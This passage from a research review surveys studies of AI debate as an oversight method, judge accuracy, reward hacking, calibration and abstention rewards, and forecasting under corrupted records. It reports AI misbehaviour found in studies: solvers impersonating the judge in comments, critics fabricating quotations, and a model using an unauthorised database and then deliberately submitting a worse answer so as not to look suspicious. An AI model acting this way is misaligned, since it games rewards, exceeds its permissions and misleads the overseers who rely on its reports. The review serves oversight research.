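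The researchers then replaced the people with AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, about the same as the human judges. When the researchers had it imitate a participant, using that person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew this persona and 77.3% if they did not. Every type of AI judge did better with debate than with consultancy.

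### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied subjects on which most people have weaker opinions. They wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words. Each of the 507 participants judged only one case, so nobody could improve with practice.

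People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The 16-point gain calls for caution because part of it only brought the debate group up to the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after, and guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. But another group, who read a debate before a group discussion, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. Across both groups, accuracy after debate was about 61%, which is very unlikely to result from guessing.

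Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned. For example, some read a debate on one question about supersonic aircraft and then answered a different question about them. Participants were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

The AI judges gave mixed results. The researchers tested them as they were and after instructing them to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. The instructed judges started near 50% because half of them received a false belief.

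| Judge | No assigned belief, before → after debate | Assigned belief, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant: the gain for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. Debate lowered accuracy most for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. The paper's title is too sweeping, because debate did help some AI judges.

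### Why the studies disagree about AI judges

Rahman and colleagues conclude that AI judges with human personas could supervise advanced models, while Carro and colleagues caution against relying on AI judges. The disagreement comes partly from what each group measured. Rahman and colleagues mostly compared AI judges' final accuracy with people's and across the two methods, while Carro and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy before and after a debate. Carro's large AI judges with no assigned belief also had much higher final accuracy than people. Rahman's results look less impressive when measured by improvement, because one AI judge only "sometimes" did better with debate than without it, according to their appendix.

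Many of the facts in Carro's experiment were probably in the AI judges' training data, so the judges had little left to learn. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge missing information, as in the hidden-story experiments, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief.

The assigned beliefs also differed. Rahman's personas included general opinions, such as whether masks work, but a judge with such an opinion could still assess a narrower claim on its merits. In Carro's experiment, the false belief often implied the wrong answer. For example, if no supersonic aircraft has ever existed, the United States cannot have restricted an existing market for supersonic flights. When Claude Sonnet 4 had a false belief, it was right only 13% of the time, and 8% after debate. Its instructions were to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change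 its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the result may therefore show which instruction it followed more closely.

GPT-4o was a judge in both studies. In Carro's study, it gained 7 points when it was assigned a belief and none when it wasn't, so the choice of model cannot be the whole explanation. Testing the same judges with both sets of claims and both kinds of persona would show which difference matters most.

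The gap in ability between debater and judge may matter too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate beat consultancy for the three pairs in which the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can check both conditions before relying on a debate.

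### Panels and weighted votes

Carro and colleagues also grouped people's answers into panels. After debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1%. Votes weighted by each person's stated confidence were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8%. Weighting makes sense because confident judges were right more often, with 74% accuracy among those who were at least 75% confident after a debate.

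The arithmetic of voting shows why panels help and when they do harm. If three judges are independent and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 0.61 this is about 66%, but for *p* = 0.4 it is only 35%. Voting thus makes a group's usual answer more likely even when that answer is wrong, as when a forged document fools most judges.

Discussion after a debate did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion among copies of the same AI model could lower accuracy. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from several AI models, whose accuracy rose from 58%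 to 64%. But those judges also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models caused the improvement.

### Persuasion without better evidence

Debaters can change a judge's verdict without adding evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had the same facts, and the rules barred them from inventing others. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on an early impression.

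These changes moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. If judges would otherwise be right 60% of the time, they would be right about 69% of the time when the truthful side used the tricks and 51% when the false side did. The study had too few judges to tell which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary padding and jargon probably have a smaller effect.

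### Debate as a source of training rewards

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model answers a question, a second model (the judge) scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The first model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of giving better answers, which is called *reward hacking*.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate prevents this. They trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the debate version, another copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge voted on it eight times. If the judge accepted the solution in a share *r* of the votes, then

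solver's reward = *r*, critic's reward = 1 − *r*

Neither reward used the correct answers, which the researchers kept for measuring accuracy. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising, but the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver had learned tricks such as writing comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

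(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The steadiness is more useful than the extra two points because, without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Such a limit may also prevent it from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely fabricated quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because its reward still depended on getting them rejected.

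Wells and colleagues found a similar problem in a smaller experiment, also on mathematics. The solver improved, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic harshly condemned every solution. In a longer format, the critic learned to say that a solution looked correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. These results come from one training run per method, but they suggest that the side that speaks last has an advantage.

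Training can also improve how debaters argue. In Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters used more evidence from the text as training made them stronger.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider the critic's dishonesty mostly acceptable because developers keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue a case, just or not, but admit that its tricks are a drawback. This is a reasonable defence of debate as a training method. It does not apply when an overseer reads a debate to find out what happened, because the fabricated quotations would then be part of the evidence.

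### What changes when someone has tampered with the evidence

The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers, and no outside party had tampered with the evidence. Debate works well under those conditions because an honest debater can usually find something the judge will recognise as true.

When an event has been deliberately obscured, debate can still expose bad reasoning about evidence both sides can see. If two AI models had debated the Katyn massacre in 1944, one could have helped the judge by questioning the papers the Soviet commission produced. But neither could have quoted the Politburo's secret execution order. Two AI debaters that search the same web may also find the same planted pages, and the honest one may have no good answer to them.

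Even a perfect debate can only show what the available evidence supports. Suppose an undetected forgery makes the evidence favour a false account by 4 to 1. A judge who started at even odds, heard every good argument and weighed them correctly would end up 80% confident in the false account. The honest debater can change this only by giving the judge reasons to suspect the forgery.

False accusations of forgery are also a problem. A debater can dismiss a genuine video as AI-generated in one sentence, while an opponent may need several paragraphs to explain how investigators matched it to satellite images. The word limits that stop critics from overwhelming a judge would make that explanation harder to give.

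Two existing experiments partly test these problems. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters both factual and misinformation sources, none of which the judges could open. Judges still improved, but factual sources were plentiful and misinformation was often hard to find, the opposite of a data void. Nobody had forged a source to deceive the debaters, either.

In *Debating Truth* (2025), He, Li and colleagues had AI models debate 500 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. The debaters used the fact-checkers' evidence, evidence from an automatic search, or no evidence. The full method, which included extra training for the AI judge, was 3.0 points more accurate than earlier methods with the fact-checkers' evidence and 1.8 points more accurate with search results. The search results could contain irrelevant material, but the researchers did not plant forgeries or remove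 important documents.

A direct test could work as follows:

1. Researchers write invented cases, so that no model can remember the answer. Each case has a file of documents and a record of who has held them.
2. They make four versions of each file. One is complete and genuine, one contains forgeries that support a false account, one lacks the decisive document, and one adds a false expert report that calls a genuine document fake.
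3. Some judges read the file alone, some hear a consultant and some hear a debate. Neither the judges nor the debaters know which version they have.
4. Judges state a probability for each account and can say that the evidence does not settle the question. The researchers score accuracy and calibration separately for each version.

Another variant would show the decisive document to only one debater, to test whether the opponent can expose an omission without knowing what is missing. The hidden-story experiments did not require debaters to do this.

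The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353

independent judgements. Four versions of the file and three ways of informing the judge make 12 groups, or about 4,200 judgements in total. That is more than eight times as many people as Carro and colleagues recruited, if each person judges one case. AI judges would be cheaper, but repeated answers from one model are not independent.

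The most worrying result would be if debate made judges more confident in the false account when the file contained forgeries. If this happened only when judges had no record of who had held each document, the remedy would be to give them that record and make the debaters argue about it.

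## Training models to weigh evidence as investigators and historians do

Training by debate rewards a model for persuading a judge. Developers can also reward a model for handling evidence well when it works alone, as most chatbots do. Either way, they need reference answers to score the model against, and for a deliberately obscured event, the most obvious reference may be part of the cover-up.

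### What models can do so far

For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), Ortu, Yook and colleagues built HistoricalMisinfo, a collection of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account and the distorted account a government or movement had promoted. They then asked five models about each event in 11 ways, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models judged which account each answer was closer to.

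When the request was neutral, the share of non-factual answers ranged from 11% (Grok-3-mini) to 32% (Mistral-7B). An answer counted as non-factual if most of the judges did not place it closer to the factual account. When the researchers asked for the false version, the share rose to between 81% and 97%. Those higher rates measure compliance rather than belief, since a model that writes a denier's speech on request may still give the true account when asked a plain question.

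Even the weakest model, Mistral-7B, rarely presented the false account as true in reply to a neutral request. It did so in 4.2% of its non-factual answers, or about 1.3% of all its answers. The most common fault was leaving out or softening the worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". This is hard for an overseer to notice because every sentence may be true. Some of it comes from the task, since a 280-character social media post has to leave things out. Models did best when asked for a fact check, a structured data record or a textbook passage.

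The exact rates are not very reliable, since one judge rated 28% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers non-factual and another rated 8%. No professional historians helped compile the events. The researchers tested medium-sized models, so stronger ones may do better. Most of the events are well documented, so a model can do well by recalling the accepted account without weighing any evidence.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' answers fit the English-speaking world of 1831 to 1930. None of the models was fully persuasive. Historians need this sense of period to understand what an author meant, but it doesn't show whether the author was lying.

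Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much work it takes to check false articles in *VEX-Bench*. They used seven models to produce 5,880 articles, then gave the usable ones to an AI fact-checking agent. Checking an article cost 12 times as much as writing it on average, and 169 times as much when the cheapest model wrote it. $100 would pay for writing about 77,000 of the cheapest articles or checking about 460 of them. When models distorted a real article instead of inventing one, the agent found support for up to 83% of the claims, depending on the method. A grader who only counted supported claims would therefore approve many misleading articles.

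Much less is known about how well AI systems verify evidence in real investigations. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, many of them about cybersecurity. Most covered collecting and analysing material, and few covered verification. More than 20 studies named fabricated output as a concern, but only one measured how often an open-source investigation system produced it. That study reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce. Researchers also tested the agents only when nobody was trying to deceive them.

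### When the official record is the answer key

Suppose the available evidence makes it 90% probable that a state carried out a massacre. Suppose also that guilty states get the official record to say "not guilty" half the time, and that innocent states are always cleared. The probability that the record says "guilty" is then

0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

A developer who scores answers against the record rewards the model for saying 45%. With the Brier score, where lower is better, the two answers can expect these scores:

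- saying 45%: 0.45 × 0.55² + 0.55 × 0.45² ≈ 0.25
- saying 90%: 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

The model that weighs the evidence correctly gets the worse score, so training pushes it towards 45%. A calibration test against the same record would not reveal the problem, because the record lists "guilty" in 45% of the cases where the model gives a probability of 45%. If the model had to give a single answer, it would learn to answer "not guilty", which matches the record 55% of the time.

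Training on more cases of the same kind would only make the model better at predicting the record. The errors also favour states that hide their guilt more often. If powerful states hide their guilt 80% of the time and weak ones 20% of the time, the model learns to treat power as a sign of innocence, and from the same evidence it estimates an 18% chance of guilt for a powerful state and 72% for a weak one.

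A developer could correct for this if they knew how often cover-ups succeed (0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9), but nobody can count the cover-ups that were never exposed.

*The Confidence Collision* (Phan, 2026) describes a related result by Yi and colleagues. If developers repeatedly retrain a model on outputs that a biased checker has approved, the model may improve at first but then drifts towards the checker's bias. Yi and colleagues proved this for a simple statistical model and saw similar behaviour in small experiments.

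Training methods take their scores from different places, so they are not all equally exposed to this problem.

### Rewards for calibration

In ordinary training on questions with known answers, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and changed the reward to

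reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that states 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while one that states 100% earns 0.20. In general, a model whose answer is right with probability *p* does best by stating *p*, and its expected reward is then

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It cannot gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0.

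The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs in a third of the examples and both in another third, so the model had to learn to be less confident when decisive evidence was missing. Questions with missing paragraphs resemble questions about an obscured event, except that nobody had replaced the missing paragraphs with false ones.

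They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. An error of 0.21 means the two differed by about 21 percentage points on average.

| Training | Accuracy on this task | Calibration error on this task | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
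| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The other tests covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, so the results are good evidence that calibration can transfer between subjects. But all the tests used answer keys that no one had deliberately falsified.

The calibration error of 0.03 is also less impressive than it looks. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Its Brier score would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, and the trained model's score of 0.21 was only slightly better. The trained model had learned to estimate its overall accuracy much better than to spot its mistakes, but an overseer checking a particular claim needs it to spot mistakes.

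In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that models trained this way were still overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. They had the model state its confidence in its reasoning separately from its confidence in its answer. The reward penalised any gap between the two when the answer was right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer was wrong. On unfamiliar tasks, this reduced the calibration error of the newer Qwen3-8B from 0.22 to 0.17. It also recovered some of the accuracy that can be lost in calibration training. One Llama model was right on 59.5% of mathematics problems after ordinary training, 52.1% after Damani's method and 56.7% after the new one.

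The reward still checks only the final answer, so the model can learn to state a suitable confidence in its reasoning without examining that reasoning. Neither method helps when the record is corrupted. In the massacre example, a calibrated model would give 45%, because that is the correct probability that the answer matches the key.

### Practice on geolocation and forecasting

Developers can avoid relying on a corrupted record by training models on questions whose answers nobody has hidden. Geolocation is an obvious choice because a photograph's coordinates can be known exactly. In *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (2026), Wu, Fang and colleagues based the reward on the distance between the model's guess and the true location. They report that the model also improved on several other geolocation tests.

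Other projects train models in habits familiar to investigators. *GeoVista* (2025) describes a model that learned to zoom in on details and search the web. It matched GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on most measures, though stronger models have since appeared. *SpotAgent* (2026) describes a model that learned to test its visual guesses with outside tools. The training in *Recognition through Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for judging whether a picture can be located and penalises it for citing objects that are not in the picture. Separate AI models assign both rewards, so the model being trained could learn to satisfy them instead of looking more carefully.

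The training in these projects carried over to other geolocation tests, but the projects don't show that it carries over to judging whether a picture is genuine. A model rewarded only for finding the place would get the full reward on a fake that shows the right gate, as the Evin clip did. Developers could add fakes and old pictures with new captions to the training data, and withhold part of the reward unless the model notices them.

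Forecasting requires more of the judgement an investigator uses, because a forecaster has to turn incomplete and conflicting reports into a probability. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The model was about as accurate as OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time, and much better calibrated.

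In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into some 50,000 training questions. Rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse, and using only the Brier score made the model explore less on hard questions, so they combined the two. Calibration then also improved on other kinds of tests. Together with Damani's results, this is the best evidence that training in one area can make a model's confidence more reliable in another.

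In both of those projects, the researchers chose the background material for the model, but in *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model found its own. The agent could run up to three web searches per question, read pages and look up financial data, and the researchers used filters intended to remove anything published after the forecast date. After training on 2,113 questions, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its average number of search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

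The trained agent's Brier score on 265 later questions was 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other models. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than all of these models, and the market's own prices scored about 0.19. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those that the market had not effectively settled. Even so, the training seems to have made the agent less overconfident without making it a useful forecaster.

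One published run shows how a good score can come from poor research. Using information available on 11 June 2026, the trained agent had to estimate how likely President Trump was to have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. In its early notes, the agent covered his 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal and asked what he would do "if elected 2024", but did not mention the war that had begun in February. It answered 20% and no such meeting took place, so the training reward would have been 0.96 out of 1.

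A forecasting model can also find the answer instead of predicting it. Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting got worse after training on questions that still contained hints, possibly because the model had learned to rely on them. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a safer approach that uses only questions settled after the model makes its forecast, so there is no answer to find. The disadvantage is that training has to wait for the outcomes. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that rewards from real events are sparse and delayed. They add that for one model trained on tens of thousands of news-based questions, nobody has tested whether the gains carry over to trading with real money or to tournaments against expert forecasters.

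Corrupted records can also affect forecasting if official statements are used to settle the answers. One of Chandak's sample questions asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister and names parliament's official announcement as the "source of truth". That is reasonable because parliament makes the appointment, but relying on an official announcement would fail for a question about who bombed the school in Minab.

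Developers could instead ask models about evidence that no suspect controls. On 2 March 2026, for example, a model could have estimated the probability that satellite images taken two days later would show new graves in Minab's cemetery. Iranian officials could not have altered those images. Training on such questions would reward a model for judging a disputed photograph well, though few answers would reveal who gave an order.

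### Grading the steps of an investigation

A reward for correct outcomes would give nearly full credit to the poorly researched Iran forecast and full credit to Bellingcat's weak error level analysis of the MH17 satellite pictures. Developers can avoid this by grading each step against a written standard. They might give marks for finding the earliest copy of a picture, testing each claim in a sentence separately, and checking whether two reports have a common source. A grader can apply such a standard without knowing what happened, so a false official record does less damage.

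The main danger is that the model learns to imitate an investigation. Copilot imitated one when it cited metadata that a news photograph did not contain. Phan cites a 2026 study by Liu and others in which models trained against an AI judge learned to write answers that deceived other AI judges too. Phan also recounts a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model found the correct answer through a database it was not authorised to use, then submitted a less exact answer because a perfect one "would look suspicious". A grader who read only the submitted answer would have missed this.

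Graders should score what the model did rather than how it described its work. Logs can show whether it ran an image search and what the search returned. Checking whether the model understood the results takes more effort, and developers can't do it for every answer in training.

Phan proposes checking a small, random share of answers against outside sources, perhaps 1% to 5%. The penalties would have to be large. Suppose a model gains 1 point for an invented check that nobody examines, and graders examine 2% of answers. Inventing checks stops paying only if the penalty *P* satisfies

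0.02 × *P* > 0.98 × 1

so it has to exceed 49 points. A rare penalty of that size could make training unstable. Phan hasn't tested the proposal, so it is not known whether the model would learn to investigate or just to write claims that survive an audit.

A model can also apply a sensible rule badly. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, gave fact-checking models evidence with source labels, such as high or low trust, then swapped the high and low labels without changing the text. Under their rule, labels could change a model's confidence and its requests for more evidence, but not its verdict. Confidence and requests changed as intended in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the swap also changed 4% to 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts.

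Putting the rule in the prompt made this worse in 14 of 15 comparisons. For one model, the share of changed verdicts rose from 8.9% to 20.0%, mostly because the prompt also advised against a firm verdict when all the evidence came from low-trust sources. Rewarding correct verdicts also raised the share for the larger Qwen3 model, from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main test. The correct verdict for every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be "refuted", which may have encouraged the model to rely on labels.

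Su and colleagues then trained the models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the swapped ones, keeping the correct verdict the same. For the smaller model, this training reduced changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six settings. It had no detectable effect on the larger model.

Their rule is stricter than a historian's would be. If the only evidence is a bare statement from a party to a war, a judge has good reason to answer "not enough evidence". A switch from "supported" to "refuted" is much harder to justify when only the labels have changed. Such reversals made up 13% to 40% of the changes in the main test.

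### Old cases with later knowledge held back

A developer could give a model only the evidence about Katyn that was available in 1944 and score its answer against the archives released in 1992. Training on many such cases, where later records make scoring much more reliable, might teach a model how much weight to give official denials, retracted testimony and missing records.

Current models have already read about the archives, and telling them to ignore what they know only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then compared their forecasts of events they had probably read about in training with their forecasts of later events. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done equally well on both. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, but only 33% for questions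 about politics and geopolitics.

The later questions might simply have been harder, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, had a worse score of 0.204. The two did about equally well on events that neither had seen.

In 98.8% of cases, reasoning models wrote out their reasoning without explicitly mentioning later events, but their forecasts benefited more from knowledge of those events than other models' forecasts did. An overseer who graded the reasoning would have given high marks to answers that depended on hindsight.

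A more reliable method is to train a model only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM from books, court records and parliamentary debates published between 1700 and 1913. They removed web addresses and modern library stamps, and built the model's practice answers from words in the old texts. Later information is still hard to keep out. Talkie, a larger model trained on text from before 1931, correctly identified the American president in 1936. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that Talkie's developers had even avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages, because they can insert present-day facts into old documents.

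These models are also much weaker than current ones. TypewriterLM answered 43% of questions correctly on an easy multiple-choice science test, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with little more than half as many parameters. Underwood and colleagues found that models trained only on historical text did best when judged by the probability they gave to suitable answers, but could not compete with commercial models at writing their own answers. For now, developers who want a model with no information about how a case ended must use a weaker one.

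Luo and colleagues mention another family, Ranke-4B, with versions whose knowledge ends at dates between 1913 and 1946. The 1946 version could in principle assess the wartime evidence about Katyn without knowing what the archives contained. For strong models, developers could use archives that open after the training data ends, but few major cases would become available each year.

The choice of cases could also mislead a model. Archives often open because a government has fallen, and people remember the cases in which the archives exposed a crime. Suppose the accused state turned out to be guilty in 95 of 100 training cases. A model that ignored the evidence and always answered 95% would have an excellent Brier score of about 0.05, but it would accuse innocent states with the same confidence. The collection therefore needs many cases in which a credible accusation turned out to be false.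 The people who compile the files also know how each case ended, so they may include the documents that now seem important and leave out the misleading ones that filled the newspapers at the time.

Invented cases avoid some of these problems because researchers know the truth and can corrupt the record themselves. Phan describes a test environment by Shah and colleagues, who generated articles with known facts and placed one false article at the top of the search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, while its stated confidence stayed high. Researchers could train models on similar material, rewarding answers that match the truth rather than the top result. But generated forgeries may share a style, and a model that learned to recognise it would do well in training but fail against a human forger. A convincing test of whether the training transfers would use real cases with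 different methods of deception.

### Rewards for abstaining and for noticing conflict

Developers can also make it worthwhile for a model to say "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, with documents supplied.

| Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
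|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| +1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the reward that treated abstaining as an error, the new reward removed about five wrong answers for every correct one it lost. On three other question sets, also with documents supplied, the ratio was between two and five to one.

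As *TIAR* (2026) points out, these rewards imply a fixed threshold. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 from answering, so it should abstain when *p* is below 50%. That is too low for accusing a state of a massacre. If a wrong answer costs *k* points instead of 1, answering pays only when

*p* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

so a penalty of 9 sets the threshold at 90%. But with that threshold, a model that was 85% sure of Soviet guilt at Katyn would say the same as one that had no idea. An overseer would learn more from the probability.

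A model can exploit the reward by abstaining too often. A common training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard question, an abstention scores higher than any wrong answer. *KARL* (2026) found that early in training this can lead a model to abstain on nearly everything. All the answers in a group then earn the same reward, so none is reinforced and the model cannot recover.

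*Abstention as an Action* (2026) explains this collapse mathematically and favours a reward like Damani's, in which the model always answers and states its confidence. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

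Rewarding abstention does not correct for a corrupted record. In the massacre example, answering "not guilty" has an expected score of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 points, compared with 0 for abstaining.

Phan suggests rewarding a model for reporting disagreement between trusted sources and lowering its confidence, rather than for choosing the official answer. When the sources agree, the developer scores accuracy and confidence as usual. This approach would help in cases like the massacre example, as long as at least one trusted source contradicted the record.

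A model could exploit this reward by sounding uncertain about everything. Phan also worries about manufactured controversy, in which somebody floods the web with false claims about a settled fact so that the model reports it as disputed. That would give a guilty government the liar's dividend automatically. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a measuring tool with the same weakness. It treats all documents equally, so it cannot distinguish a dispute among good sources from one caused by a conspiracy website. Having a model assess the documents' trustworthiness first raised the score on one test only from 85.03 to 85.19.

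Phan would count a conflict only when the sources on both sides are trustworthy and have a known origin. This would stop the Pravda network from creating a dispute by itself. But somebody has to decide which sources qualify, and a list that favoured governments could hide a real dispute, as it might have done with Katyn in 1950.
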